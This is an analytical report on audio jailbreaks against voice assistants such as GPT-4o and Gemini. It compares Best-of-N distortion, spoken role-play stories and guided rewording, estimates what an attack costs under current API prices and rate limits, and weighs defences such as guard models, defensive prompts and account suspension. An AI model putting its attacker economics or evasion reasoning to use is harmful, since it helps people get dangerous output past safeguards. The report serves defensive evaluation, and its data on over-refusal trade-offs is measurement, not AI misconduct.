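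The 98% for Gemini needs more caution than the 65% for GPT‑4o. Peng and colleagues had people check 180 answers, and the judge did well, with only three false alarms. But they sampled at most one success and one failure for each pair of model and attack, so people checked no more than one of the roughly 240 Best-of-N answers counted as successes against Gemini. In the original Best-of-N experiment, people rejected 14% of the flagged answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash, often because the model had only transcribed the clip. If the judge wrongly flagged even one answer in 1,000, a request that the model always refuses would have a 45% chance of being counted as a success within 600 attempts.

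Single audio edits rarely worked. Together, the 18 edits succeeded on 14 of the 246 requests on GPT‑4o, compared with 8 for the unedited recordings. On Gemini they succeeded on 23, compared with 14. Peng and colleagues attribute the much higher Best-of-N success rates to its more complex combinations of edits. That may be part of the reason, but Best-of-N also made 33 times as many attempts.

Changing the speaker had even less effect. Plain requests succeeded 3–4% of the time on GPT‑4o and 4–8% on Gemini across male and female voices, three accents, three other speech synthesisers and six human readers. Language mattered somewhat more. Of the nine languages tested, Arabic had the highest success rate on both models (8% on GPT‑4o and 13% on Gemini).

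The same paper compares speech and text more cleanly than the Best-of-N experiment did, because the typed and spoken requests went to the same model. On GPT‑4o, DeepInception succeeded 2% of the time when typed and 25% when spoken. On Gemini, the jailbreak template's success rate rose from 12% when typed to 72% when spoken. Hughes and colleagues had seen the same pattern with spoken prefixes on Gemini 1.5. It now seems to hold for GPT‑4o too, at least for attacks that depend on wording.

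### Stories in a persuasive voice

Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested in *Now You Hear Me* whether a speaker's style can make a model less likely to refuse. They used a speech synthesiser to deliver the DeepInception jailbreak in five styles, including authoritative, warm and playful. They tested GPT‑4o Realtime and Gemini 2.0 Flash through the companies' APIs at default settings, and GPT‑4o again served as judge.

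Their headline figure, a 98.26% success rate on Gemini, comes from 30 rounds of AdvWave, the guided rewording that Peng and colleagues also used, with the best-scoring style from each round carried into the next. The abstract links the figure to the narrative format, which is a different attack. The table reports the steps separately. Its first row uses 300 plain requests from the JailbreakBench set, and the other rows use the 520 requests in AdvBench.

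| | Attempts per request | GPT‑4o Realtime | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, neutral voice | 1 | 1% | 4% |
| Story, typed | 1 | 44% | 86% |
| Story, neutral voice | 1 | 48% | 84% |
| Story, best of the five styles | 1 | 58% | 89% |
| Guided rewording, neutral voice | up to 30 | 89% | 90% |
| Guided rewording, with styles | up to 30 | 95% | 98% |

On Gemini, the wording accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. The typed story succeeded 86% of the time, and no style of delivery improved on that by more than three points. On GPT‑4o, the best style beat a neutral voice by ten points, but Yu and colleagues picked it from five after seeing the results on the same requests, which slightly inflates its advantage. Averaged over three test sets, the five styles had success rates of 54% to 57% on GPT‑4o, against 48% for the neutral voice, and 85% to 89% on Gemini, against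 87%. The paper's claim that styled speech adds 10 to 20 points on average fits only the third model in the study, the open Qwen2.5‑Omni.

Without the story, delivery made almost no difference. An urgent tone raised the success rate of plain requests from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT‑4o and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini, or about two and four more successful requests out of 300, respectively.

Yu and colleagues also tried human readers, but on only 20 requests, so each request changes the success rate by five points. On Gemini, the typed story succeeded on 60% of this sample, compared with 86% of the full set. They attribute the lower rates to the small sample, but a random sample of 20 would score that low only about once in 250 draws. Perhaps Google updated the model between the two runs, or the judge graded differently.

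### False news on request

In February 2026, NewsGuard, a company that catalogues false claims in the news, tested three consumer products, ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+, on 20 false claims (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026, in *Risky AI*). The testers raised each claim in three ways: a neutral question about whether it was true, a leading question that assumed it was true, and a malicious request for a script presenting it as fact. Some of the malicious prompts also included instructions meant to get round the products' safeguards.

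In NewsGuard's test, ChatGPT repeated the false claim in 13 of its 60 answers, Gemini in 14 and Alexa+ in none. Most of the failures came from malicious prompts, which succeeded 10 of 20 times on ChatGPT and 9 of 20 times on Gemini. NewsGuard's opening paragraph swaps these two rates, but only the order given here fits the totals, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* gives the same order when describing NewsGuard's chart. Both bots repeated foreign disinformation most often, Gemini for 6 of 15 prompts and ChatGPT for 5 of 15. Gemini repeated a false health claim once, and ChatGPT never did.

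Alexa+ repeated none of the false claims NewsGuard tested, and NewsGuard concludes that access to accurate news can stop a voice assistant from spreading falsehoods. It supports this with an email from an Amazon vice president, who mentioned both the company's partnerships with news organisations and its guardrails. Access to news would help with the neutral question, but a model with accurate information can still write a false script on request, so the guardrails seem the likelier explanation for the refusals of malicious prompts. The sample is also small enough that a product that complied with one malicious prompt in eight would still refuse all 20 about 7% of the time.

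A false radio bulletin is a milder request than most in HarmBench, and companies may well set a different threshold for refusing it. NewsGuard names the products but not the model versions. Analysts score the answers in NewsGuard's regular chatbot tests, the *AI False Claims Monitor*, and presumably people scored the voice answers too. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that a user's subscription, location and earlier conversations can all change a chatbot's answers, so the same prompts might get different answers on another account.

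### One attempt against 7,200

These figures, which range from 0% for Alexa+ to 98% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, cannot be ranked together, if only because they are based on different numbers of attempts. A one-attempt rate is the average per-attempt probability of success over the test set, while the rate at N attempts also depends on how that probability varies from request to request.

Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a harmful answer on each attempt at any request, while another always answers 30% of the requests and never answers the rest. With one attempt per request, the first model fails on 0.1% of requests and the second on 30%. With 7,200 attempts per request, the first fails on 99.9% and the second still on 30%. Which model is safer depends on how persistent its users are, and neither the one-attempt failure rate nor the 7,200-attempt rate can be worked out from the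 other.

Attacks given different numbers of attempts can sometimes still be ranked within one study, because the cumulative success rate can only rise with more attempts. In *JALMBench*, guided rewording succeeded on 91% of requests to GPT‑4o within 30 attempts, and Best-of-N succeeded on 65% within 600. Best-of-N therefore succeeded on at most 65% within its first 30 attempts, so guided rewording was the stronger attack at 30 attempts and probably at any larger number. On Gemini, Best-of-N had a higher success rate but also 20 times as many attempts, so the results don't show which attack is stronger.

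Success rates can differ widely between studies, even when both allow only one attempt per request. Peng and colleagues played DeepInception to Gemini 2.0 Flash in a neutral synthetic voice and report a success rate of 32%. Yu and colleagues did the same and report 84%. Their rates for plain requests were close, at 6% and 4% respectively.

Differences between the judges may explain much of the gap. When someone asks a harmful question directly, the model usually either refuses or helps. When the question is part of a story, the model can also play along while supplying little usable information. On the five-point scale, related but unspecific content gets a 3 and counts as a failure, whereas Yu and colleagues asked GPT‑4o for a yes-or-no verdict, which may have counted more of these answers as successful attacks. The teams also used different decoding settings and different requests. AdvBench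 contains many near-duplicates, so a model that complies with requests on one topic can fail a whole cluster of similar ones. Peng and colleagues used only 50 of its prompts, while Yu and colleagues used all 520.

The failure rate also depends on the unit counted. NewsGuard counts prompts, so ChatGPT's 13 failures out of 60 give a rate of 22%. Most jailbreak researchers would count claims instead. Between 10 and 13 of the 20 claims got through at least once in three attempts, so the same answers would give a rate of 50% to 65%.

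NewsGuard's test, the latest of these, took place five months before OpenAI launched GPT‑Live, so none of the rates describes the current products. A developer's claim that one release is safer than the last, such as the one Diario TI reported for GPT‑Live‑1.1, can't be compared with these rates without the number of attempts, the test set and the criteria for judging responses.

### Does heavy sampling still matter?

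If a single well-worded request often works, an attacker has less reason to send thousands of distorted clips. The evidence for this is strongest for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Splitting each request between speech and text succeeded on 231 of the 246 requests in *JALMBench* at the first attempt, while 600 rounds of distortion succeeded on 240. Some of the nine additional successes may be judging errors. The split attack requires an interface that accepts typed text alongside the audio.

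In the same benchmark, GPT‑4o was harder to break in one attempt. No attack had a success rate above 35%, although spoken stories had higher rates in the other two jailbreak studies. Repeated attempts were more successful in *JALMBench*, especially when the attacker reworded the request. Forty persuasive rewordings succeeded on 83% of the requests, compared with 65% for 600 distortions. Averaged over the 12 models, a successful attack took about 58 attempts with Best-of-N, 13 with persuasive rewording and 4 with guided rewording.

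The two methods can also be combined, but how much this helps depends on why a good wording sometimes fails. The best spoken story had a 58% success rate on GPT‑4o Realtime. If every request had a 58% chance on each attempt, three attempts would succeed on 93% of them. If the story always worked on 58% of the requests and never on the others, repeating it would add nothing. Yu and colleagues report a rate for each style but not how many requests succeeded under at least one style, so these rates don't distinguish the two cases.

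The spoken-prefix results from the Best-of-N experiment point towards the first case. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best prefix alone succeeded on 34% of requests, while a prefix with repeated random distortion succeeded on 87%. Many requests that failed once with a good prefix therefore succeeded after repeated attempts.

Heavy sampling probably matters most for requests that the model still refuses when they are well worded. Shen and colleagues give one example, in which GPT‑4o refused a question about chemical weapons even though it was set inside a story. Such refusals are more likely for weapons requests than for fraudulent emails or fake news bulletins, which a voice assistant may produce after one or two attempts. Overall success rates don't show whether thousands of distorted clips would overcome these refusals or would work only on the easier requests that had already succeeded with a story.

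## What a query budget costs in money and time

Sending thousands of distorted clips is practical only if each one is cheap and quick. Feng and colleagues argue that researchers should judge audio attacks by computation, delay, number of queries and ease of detection, as well as by success rate. The money and time an attack takes depend mostly on the companies' prices and limits, and OpenAI's have changed a lot since the 2024 experiments.

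### The price of one attempt

For each attempt, the attacker pays for the audio input, the model's answer and the grading of that answer. Distorting a recording on the attacker's own computer adds almost nothing to the cost. An attack that changes the words also needs new speech each time, which costs half a cent for ten seconds at Google's August 2026 price for speech synthesis.

Hughes and colleagues attacked GPT‑4o through OpenAI's Realtime API, which charges by the token. According to OpenAI's cost guide, one second of the user's speech is 10 audio tokens and one second of the model's speech is 20. As of 12 October 2026, OpenAI charged $32 per million audio input tokens and $64 per million audio output tokens for GPT‑Realtime‑2.1. The model's speech therefore costs four times as much per second as the user's.

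An attempt with a ten-second spoken request and a ten-second spoken answer costs 1.6 cents, with 0.32 cents for the request's 100 tokens and 1.28 cents for the answer's 200. Many refusals are shorter, and a three-second refusal would cut the total to about 0.7 cents. The interface also returns a transcript of its answer, which adds roughly a tenth to the bill at the ratio of text to audio in OpenAI's sample usage record. If the answer came only as text, it would cost about 0.16 cents, and the whole attempt about 0.5 cents.

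The Realtime API sends the entire conversation to the model again at every turn, so later turns cost more, although a steep discount on repeated input removes most of the increase. Resending the conversation hardly affects the cost of Best-of-N, because every attempt starts a new one, and it would add a little to the cost of the two-turn stories that Shen and colleagues played to ChatGPT.

OpenAI's current price for both GPT‑Live‑1 and version 1.1 is 5 cents per active minute, billed by the second. Active time includes silence and waiting. The 20-second exchange costs 1.67 cents, plus the cost of the background model if the voice model delegates the question. With the default settings, opening a session over WebRTC, a standard for live audio in browsers and apps, costs 1.25 cents, the price of 15 seconds, even if the model refuses immediately.

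As of 9 August 2026, Google charged $3 per million audio input tokens and $12 per million audio output tokens for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview. At 25 tokens per second in each direction, the same exchange cost 0.375 cents, less than a quarter of the price on GPT‑Realtime‑2.1. Google also offered a free tier with lower limits, on which it used customers' content to improve its products. These prices predate Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 3.8 Live, which Digital Matters' *Gemini 3.8 Live* (2026) described as generally available on 21 October, so the current models may be priced differently.

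Grading can cost almost nothing or nearly as much as the attempt itself. At OpenAI's October prices, a judge that reads 1,000 tokens of instructions, request and answer and replies with one word costs 0.01 cents with GPT‑6 Luna (the cheapest of OpenAI's main text models), 0.2 cents with GPT‑6.1 Sol and 1 cent with GPT‑6 Astra. A person would need 20 hours to grade 7,200 ten-second answers by listening to them.

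### One request at three budgets

The table shows what one request costs if the model refuses every attempt and the attacker uses up the whole budget. Each attempt is the 20-second exchange described above.

| | Per attempt | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 7,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑Realtime‑2.1 | 1.6¢ | $1.60 | $16 | $115 |
| GPT‑Realtime‑2.1 mini | 0.5¢ | $0.50 | $5 | $36 |
| GPT‑Live‑1, without background model | 1.67¢ | $1.67 | $17 | $120 |
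| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview (August price) | 0.375¢ | $0.38 | $3.75 | $27 |
| Grading with GPT‑6.1 Sol | 0.2¢ | $0.20 | $2 | $14 |
| Time, one session at a time | 20 s | 33 min | 5.6 h | 40 h |

The full Best-of-N budget for one request on GPT‑Realtime‑2.1 costs about $130, including grading. A curious user probably wouldn't spend that much, but it is a small sum for anyone with a serious purpose. A hundred attempts cost less than two dollars on any of these models.

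The times assume that both sides speak at normal speed and the model answers without a pause. A one-second pause before each answer would add two hours at N = 7,200.

In the ChatGPT app, money matters less than time. A subscriber pays a flat fee but can hold only one conversation at a time, within the plan's allowance. Someone who plays clips to a phone therefore can't finish faster than the time in the last row of the table, and starting each conversation adds to that. At Shen and colleagues' pace of about 100 conversations a day, 7,200 attempts would take 72 days.

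### Stopping at the first success

An attacker who stops once a request breaks doesn't pay for the rest of the budget. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected bill for one request with a cap of N attempts is

c · [1 − (1 − p)^N] / p

The expression in square brackets is the chance of success within N attempts. Dividing the expected cost by that chance gives an average cost per success of c/p, whatever the cap. At 1.8 cents per attempt, which covers GPT‑Realtime‑2.1 and grading by GPT‑6.1 Sol, that is 18 cents for a request with p = 0.1, $1.80 for p = 0.01, $18 for p = 0.001 and $180 for p = 0.0001.

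An attacker working through a list of requests doesn't know which ones are hard, so they also pay for the ones that fail. The next table applies the formula to the five requests used to illustrate the growth curve, with p from 0.1 down to 0.

| Cap per request | Expected attempts, all five | Expected successes | Attempts per success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 368 | 1.74 | 212 | $3.81 |
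| 1,000 | 2,694 | 2.73 | 988 | $18 |
| 10,000 | 17,431 | 3.63 | 4,800 | $86 |

Stopping early saves more as the cap rises, from about a quarter of attempts at the lowest cap to nearly two-thirds at the highest. Without it, the attacker would make 500, 5,000 and 50,000 attempts at the three caps. Most of the attempts that are still made go to requests that rarely or never break. At a cap of 10,000, the request with p = 0 uses 10,000 attempts and the one with p = 0.0001 uses another 6,300 on average, which is 94% of the total.

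Returns diminish faster than the averages suggest. Raising the cap from 100 to 1,000 adds about one success for 2,326 more attempts. Raising it again to 10,000 adds slightly less than one success for 14,737 more attempts, or about $290 per extra success. An attacker who will accept an answer to any of the five requests should expect to pay very little, while one who needs a particular answer may pay hundreds of dollars and still not get it.

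Rewording a request can save far more than stopping early. In *JALMBench*, up to 30 rounds of guided rewording succeeded on more requests against GPT‑4o's audio model than 600 distorted clips did. At current GPT‑Realtime‑2.1 prices, all 30 attempts would cost about 70 cents, including grading and speech synthesis but not the model that rewords the request. The 600 distorted clips would cost $10.80. Because these figures combine current prices with an older model's success rates, they show only the difference in cost between the methods.

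### What the researchers could afford

Speech was much more expensive when Hughes and colleagues ran their experiments. When OpenAI launched the Realtime API in 2024, it charged $100 per million input audio tokens and $200 per million output audio tokens, slightly more than three times the current rates. If speech used the same number of tokens then, the 20-second exchange cost 5 cents and using the full budget on one request cost $360.

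The attack never succeeded on some requests to GPT‑4o, and the more than 300,000 attempts on those requests would have cost over $15,000 at 5 cents each. Shorter recordings and quick refusals would have reduced the total, and the team may not have paid the list price, since OpenAI helped with access.

Attacking by text was far cheaper than attacking by voice. Hughes and colleagues report that Best-of-N, with up to 100 attempts per request, cost $9 on the text version of GPT‑4o and succeeded on half of the 159 test requests. The failed requests must have used about 8,000 attempts, and the maximum for all 159 was 15,900, so each attempt cost between 0.06 and 0.11 cents. The same number of 20-second voice attempts would have cost $400 to $800 at launch prices.

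These costs are probably why the published experiments that combine a spoken prefix with Best-of-N cover Gemini but not GPT‑4o's voice interface. The budget for Gemini was 6,000 attempts per request. The same budget on GPT‑4o could have cost up to $47,700 for the 159 requests, not counting the extra length of the prefix. Stopping each request at its first success would have cut this sharply if the prefix had worked as well as it did on Gemini, but nobody could have known that in advance.

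Rate limits also constrained the researchers, who could test single distortions on GPT‑4o with only 74 of the 159 requests. A reader might easily mistake the effect of this smaller sample for a difference between GPT‑4o and Gemini.

### Session limits and rate limits

Google closes a Live API connection after about 10 minutes and an audio-only session after 15. According to a copy of an OpenAI developer post on Glama, a third-party site, the maximum for a Realtime session is 60 minutes, up from 30. At 20 seconds per attempt, a 15-minute session allows 45 attempts and a 60-minute session allows 180. These time limits have little effect on Best-of-N, which consists of very short conversations.

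Rate limits restrict how much a customer can send at once or within a given period. OpenAI sets them by account tier. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini*, a customer's tier rises automatically with use and spending. In the table, "call" means the same as OpenAI's "request."

| Model or service | Lowest paid tier | Higher tiers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑Live‑1 | 25 sessions at once | up to 500 sessions at once |
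| GPT‑Realtime‑2.1 mini | 200 calls and 40,000 tokens a minute | up to 20,000 calls and 15 million tokens a minute |
| GPT‑4o mini Realtime (deprecated) | 200 calls a minute, 1,000 a day | no daily cap from the second tier |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* and the last from its *GPT-4o Mini Realtime*. OpenAI had not published the corresponding limits for GPT‑Live‑1.1 when the model reached developers in November, as Diario TI reported, though each version has its own limit on simultaneous sessions. Google allows each project 1,000 simultaneous Live API sessions and 4 million tokens a minute on its Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Its limits on the Gemini Developer API vary by usage tier.

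Even the lowest current limit allows a Best-of-N attack on one request. A customer with 25 GPT‑Live‑1 sessions open could make 75 of the 20-second attempts a minute and finish 7,200 in 96 minutes. A full day at that rate would cost $1,800, so most attackers would run out of money before the rate limit became the main obstacle. The limits are this high because a business that answers 25 callers at once needs the same capacity.

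The older daily cap of 1,000 calls was much stricter. Under it, 7,200 attempts take eight days, and a full Best-of-N run on 159 requests, with up to 1,144,800 attempts, could take more than three years. Such a cap hinders a research team testing a whole benchmark far more than an attacker who wants one answer and can wait eight days.

### Do lower limits protect a model?

A rate limit caps an attacker's total queries only if the attacker has a deadline or gives up. If the limit is ten times lower, a patient attacker waits ten times longer. A fairer test of whether rate limits protect is to assume that they do hold the attacker to a fixed number of attempts.

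In the five-request example, cutting the query cap from 1,000 to 100 lowers the average success rate by about 20 points. The attack still succeeds almost every time on the easiest request and more often than not on the second easiest, but its chance of success on either of the next two falls by more than 80%. The lower cap protects the requests that the model already refuses most reliably, but does little for the easiest ones, which need protection most.

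In the text results of Hughes and colleagues, the effect of a cap on attempts varies between models. On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the successes at N = 10,000 came within the first 100 attempts, so a cap of 100 would have left more than half of them in place. On the Gemini models, only 22% to 30% came that early, so the same cap would have prevented most of them.

Price limits an attacker's attempts, as a cap does. Excluding grading, ten dollars bought 200 voice attempts on GPT‑4o at launch prices and buys 625 on GPT‑Realtime‑2.1. The extra attempts raise the average success rate on the five requests from 41% to about 51%. A threefold price increase would lower the rate by about as much.

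A cap on queries would still be useful if the requests that take thousands of attempts were also the most dangerous. There is only slight evidence that they are, such as one chemical weapons question that GPT‑4o refused when Shen and colleagues set it inside a story.

Low query caps do the least against attacks that change a request's wording. On Gemini 1.5, Best-of-N with a good spoken prefix needed only about 30 attempts to match what it achieved in 6,000 without one, so a limit of 100 would not have prevented that result.

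## Safeguards against repeated attempts

Prices and rate limits apply to every caller regardless of what they request, while safeguards depend on content. Some safeguards judge each attempt separately. Safety training makes the model refuse, a guard model screens the request, and an output check screens the answer. Others judge a series of attempts. The provider counts how often the model has refused requests from one account, looks for near-identical requests, and warns or suspends the customer who sends them. Repeated attempts give an attacker more chances to get past the single-attempt safeguards, but they also make the checks on a series more likely to detect the attack.

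### What extra attempts do to each kind of check

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.01, that chance is 63% after 100 attempts. An output check that catches 90% of harmful answers lowers p to 0.001 and the chance after 100 attempts to 9.5%, but the chance is 63% again after 1,000 attempts. With a second check that is equally effective and fails independently of the first, an attacker would need 10,000 attempts for the same 63% chance, which would cost about $160 at the current GPT‑Realtime‑2.1 price for a 20-second exchange.

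This arithmetic assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of getting past the check. That may not hold for a guard that works from a transcript, because distorting the audio doesn't change the words. Such a guard will probably block either every clip of a request, which brings p to zero, or none of them. So a guard that blocks every clip of 90% of harmful requests is far better than one that has a 90% chance of blocking each clip, though both would score the same in a test that sends each request once.

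Now suppose the provider's monitoring flags each attempt at a harmful request with probability q. The chance of at least one flag in N attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^N, so the attacker's own formula now favours the provider. One flag is weak grounds for action, since monitors raise false alarms, so a provider might suspend an account at the k-th flag. The attacker then gets about k/q attempts, and the chance of a harmful answer before suspension is

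1 − [q(1 − p) / (1 − (1 − q)(1 − p))]^k

The table uses q = 0.3 and k = 10, which I chose only for illustration and which allow about 33 attempts on average.

| Per-attempt probability | Success in 7,200 attempts, no account check | Success before suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | >99.9% | 96% |
| 0.01 | >99.9% | 28% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 3.3% |
| 0.0001 | 51% | 0.3% |

Even a poor monitor helps. If it flagged only 3% of attempts, the request with p = 0.001 would succeed before suspension 28% of the time, compared with 99.9% without the suspension rule. The rule works like a low query cap that most ordinary customers never reach, and it has the same weakness on easy requests. It also depends on the provider being able to link the attempts to one customer and acting at once.

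### A guard model and a defensive prompt on ten open models

The fullest test of safeguards against repeated spoken attempts is the May 2026 study by Feng and colleagues. They converted 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench to synthetic speech and played them to ten open audio models with 3 to 30 billion parameters.

Two of the attacks used 20 versions of each harmful request. One distorted the signal at random, and the other varied the speaker, drawing at random from 3,780 combinations of language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speaking rate. Only 283 of the second attack's 2,000 clips were in English. The rest were machine translations, so this attack changed the words as well as the sound.

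The team tried two defences. The first, VoiceShield, is a guard model built on Whisper that screens each clip and returns a fixed refusal if it classifies the clip as malicious. The second is a defensive prompt, a standing instruction to answer harmless requests normally, including educational or fictional ones on sensitive subjects, and to refuse operational help with harm. The table gives averages over the ten models.

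| | Benign refusal rate | Plain request | Role-play story | Varied speaker, N = 20 | Distorted signal, N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 17.1% | 7.1% | 37.6% | 45.8% | 22.3% |
| Input guard | 30.7% | 4.4% | 16.2% | 44.1% | 18.9% |
| Defensive prompt | 46.1% | 0.3% | 9.7% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

The guard worked well against openly manipulative wording, cutting the success rate of jailbreak instructions read aloud from 17.6% to 0.4%. It made almost no difference against varied speakers, and the small drop may be noise. On one model, MOSS‑Audio‑8B, success rose from 59% to 61% with the guard. A filter that only blocks clips can't make more attacks succeed, so results evidently vary by a couple of points between runs for other reasons.

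Repetition is part of the explanation, since the attacker needs only one of 20 clips to get past both the guard and the model. Translation may also contribute if VoiceShield is weaker outside English, but the paper's breakdown of successful clips by language combines the defended and undefended runs, so it doesn't show whether this is the case.

The defensive prompt did much better, but the models also refused nearly half (46.1%) of the harmless requests. The prompt seems to have made harmful answers rarer without eliminating them. With it in place, plain requests succeeded in 3 of 1,000 request-model pairs, and repeating them with 20 varied speakers raised that to 98. Without the prompt, the same 20 attempts increased success only about sixfold. Twenty attempts are too few to show whether 200 or 2,000 would undo the prompt's gains.

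The averages combine very different results across models. On Fun‑Audio‑Chat‑8B, the prompt cut the varied-speaker attack's success rate from 44% to 13% and raised refusals of harmless requests from 14% to 26%, a trade-off some developers might accept. On Voxtral‑Small, it cut the attack's success rate from 66% to 5% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 51%. On MOSS‑Audio‑4B, the attack succeeded more often with the prompt (22%) than without it (12%), although the model with the prompt refused three-quarters of harmless requests.

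Twenty attempts took 75 seconds with varied speakers and 58 seconds with distorted signals, while one plain request took 3.3 seconds. Preparing the audio took more than half of the time for the repeated attempts, and the model's answers and the judge took the rest. A role-play story took 12 seconds and succeeded nearly as often as 20 varied speakers, so Feng and colleagues call it the most practical of the fast attacks.

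An automatic judge scored everything. On a sample, it agreed well with four graduate students, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for harmful answers and 0.81 for refusals (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The study tested no closed systems, and Feng and colleagues warn that a commercial service's interface, safety layers and streaming may behave quite differently.

### Output checks

An output check has an advantage over an input guard in defending against Best-of-N because the attack distorts the request. A harmful answer to a fast, noisy clip contains the same kind of material as a harmful answer to a clean one, so an attacker who changes the sound at random is not searching directly for answers that get past the check.

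The available tests of this idea are on text. *Depth, Not Breadth* comes closest to repeated sampling, with 100 requests and 100 attempts at each, but it compared a classifier that screens requests with a defence that rewrites them before the model answers. How often a defence stopped a single attempt did not predict how well it withstood many. The ranking of the attacks reversed between the two types of defence, so a developer who tests with only one attack could choose the wrong defence. SAGE, a published rewriting defence, has a reported average success rate of 99% and withstood each of the paper's attacks used alone. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the defence, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 63% of the time.

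In another text experiment, *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) put classifiers on both the request and the answer. The classifiers helped somewhat, but the rewriting attack PAIR still succeeded more than half the time. With OpenAI's classifier, refusals also rose significantly on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look risky. Because PAIR learns from earlier answers, its success doesn't show how well blind resampling would work against the same filters.

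*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a stronger classifier that reads each piece of the answer in the context of the whole conversation, so it can catch an answer that looks innocent without the question. The paper compares it with a pair of classifiers, one for the input and one for the output as it streams. Testers found only one universal jailbreak against the single classifier, meaning one method that works across many requests, and finding it took 100 hours. But hours of skilled work don't show how many attempts a Best-of-N attacker would need, and that attacker doesn't need a universal method.

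Hughes and colleagues ran Best-of-N on typed requests against two defended systems, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. The first was a version of Llama with circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal processing when harmful content starts to form. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests, compared with 94% for a comparable undefended model. The second was Cygnet, a commercial system that combines circuit breakers with undisclosed defences. There the attack succeeded on 67% of requests after the team had tuned the system prompt. Both results come from text models, so the effect of a good output classifier on thousands of distorted voice clips can only be inferred.

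### What OpenAI and Google say they run

OpenAI describes voice safeguards that act on individual conversations and others that act on users. When it launched GPT‑Realtime‑2 in May 2026, it said that it runs "active classifiers" over Realtime API sessions and can halt a conversation that violates its content guidelines. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) states that the system checks inputs and outputs as a conversation unfolds, and that the monitoring, review and enforcement used for the text models also apply to GPT‑Live. For biological and chemical risks, automated monitors can "degrade user experience for repeated abuse", and OpenAI takes action against individual users where necessary. OpenAI doesn't say how many refusals or flags count as repeated abuse.

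The card gives less information about distorted speech. Red-teamers, whom OpenAI asked to attack the models, tried "audio-specific perturbations", but they tested the safety training with the system-level safeguards switched off. OpenAI reports no success rates or attempt counts. The card also covers only GPT‑Live. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT's Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026) reports that video and screen sharing will stay on Advanced for now, so some of ChatGPT's voice traffic will still run on the older model after December.

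OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains to developers how the company handles repeated attempts. Classifiers sort requests by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access. OpenAI can also delay a suspicious user's answers while it runs further checks, and it can block individual users.

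A Best-of-N run can use up its whole budget in under two hours, far less than seven days, so protection during the run would have to come from the errors, the delayed answers and the blocks on individual users. It's also unclear how far these rules apply to voice. OpenAI wrote them for GPT‑5 and says it may currently restrict users over risky biology or chemistry activity, which is a small part of what benchmarks such as HarmBench contain. However, the Realtime API accepts the same identifier for individual users, and the page's sample code applies it to GPT‑Realtime‑2.1.

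That identifier matters because Best-of-N opens a new conversation for every attempt. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells developers to send the same identifier for a user each time they create a session, since it doesn't carry over between sessions. If a developer omits the identifier, which is optional, OpenAI sees only the developer's organisation, and a penalty for one caller may affect all of that developer's customers.

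The only Google safeguard that the Best-of-N experiments document is the Gemini API's optional safety filter. It can protect a developer's app from its users, but it can't stop a customer who controls the settings. The guardrails that OpenAI lets developers add to their voice agents have the same limit. Google may well monitor accounts too, but attack success rates wouldn't show this.

### Recognising a repeated request

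Best-of-N attacks on speech ought to be easy to recognise, because they change the sound of a request but not its words. In a check of 160 distorted clips, Feng and colleagues found that Whisper got only 1.9% of words wrong on average, and no more than 10% in nearly all of them. A provider that compared transcripts would see almost the same sentence hundreds of times, usually followed by a refusal. ChatGPT's safety infrastructure already works partly on written messages, so some of the text needed for this comparison is available. The original Best-of-N experiments may have used harsher distortions than Feng's, though, which would make the transcripts less accurate.

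Matching transcripts would be less effective against the varied-speaker attack, which spreads one request over ten languages, and even less effective against rewording. A provider could compare meanings instead of words, but this would produce more false matches. Rewording also needs far fewer attempts, so it leaves less evidence to detect. Detection is therefore likely to work best against the attack that already needs the most queries.

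Repetition alone is a poor reason to suspend an account. A company that answers its phone with a voice model will receive the same few questions from thousands of callers through one account, so the provider has to combine repetition with some sign of harm, such as refusals by the model.

Honest speakers can also repeat a refused request in a different-sounding voice, which is how a Best-of-N attack begins. For example, someone asks a harmless question in a noisy kitchen, the model mishears a word and refuses, and the speaker asks again, louder and more slowly. Unlike an attacker, most people give up or rephrase after two or three tries, so a threshold of ten attempts would spare nearly all of them, while a threshold of three would not.

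### False alarms and delay

If false alarms occur at random, a harmless user is unlikely to collect many flags. Suppose monitoring wrongly flags one harmless turn in 1,000. A user who speaks 1,000 harmless turns would collect one flag on average, and only about one such user in nine million would collect ten or more.

False alarms probably fall repeatedly on the same people. A toxicologist or a crime novelist would set off the classifier day after day, and so might a person whose accent the system handles badly. Feng and colleagues raise this concern about speech safety in general, because models may behave differently across accents, ages and recording conditions. HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* reports that more than 150 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features. A rule that wrongly suspended one in 100,000 of them each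 week would affect about 1,500 people.

Researchers have started to measure false refusals on speech as well as text. *AEGIS* (2026), a defence for open audio models, reports false refusals on a spoken version of XSTest and the share of attack clips that draw an unsafe answer. Feng and colleagues sent each harmless request only once, so their 17% and 46% are failure rates for a first try. They did not measure how often a misunderstood speaker succeeds on a second try.

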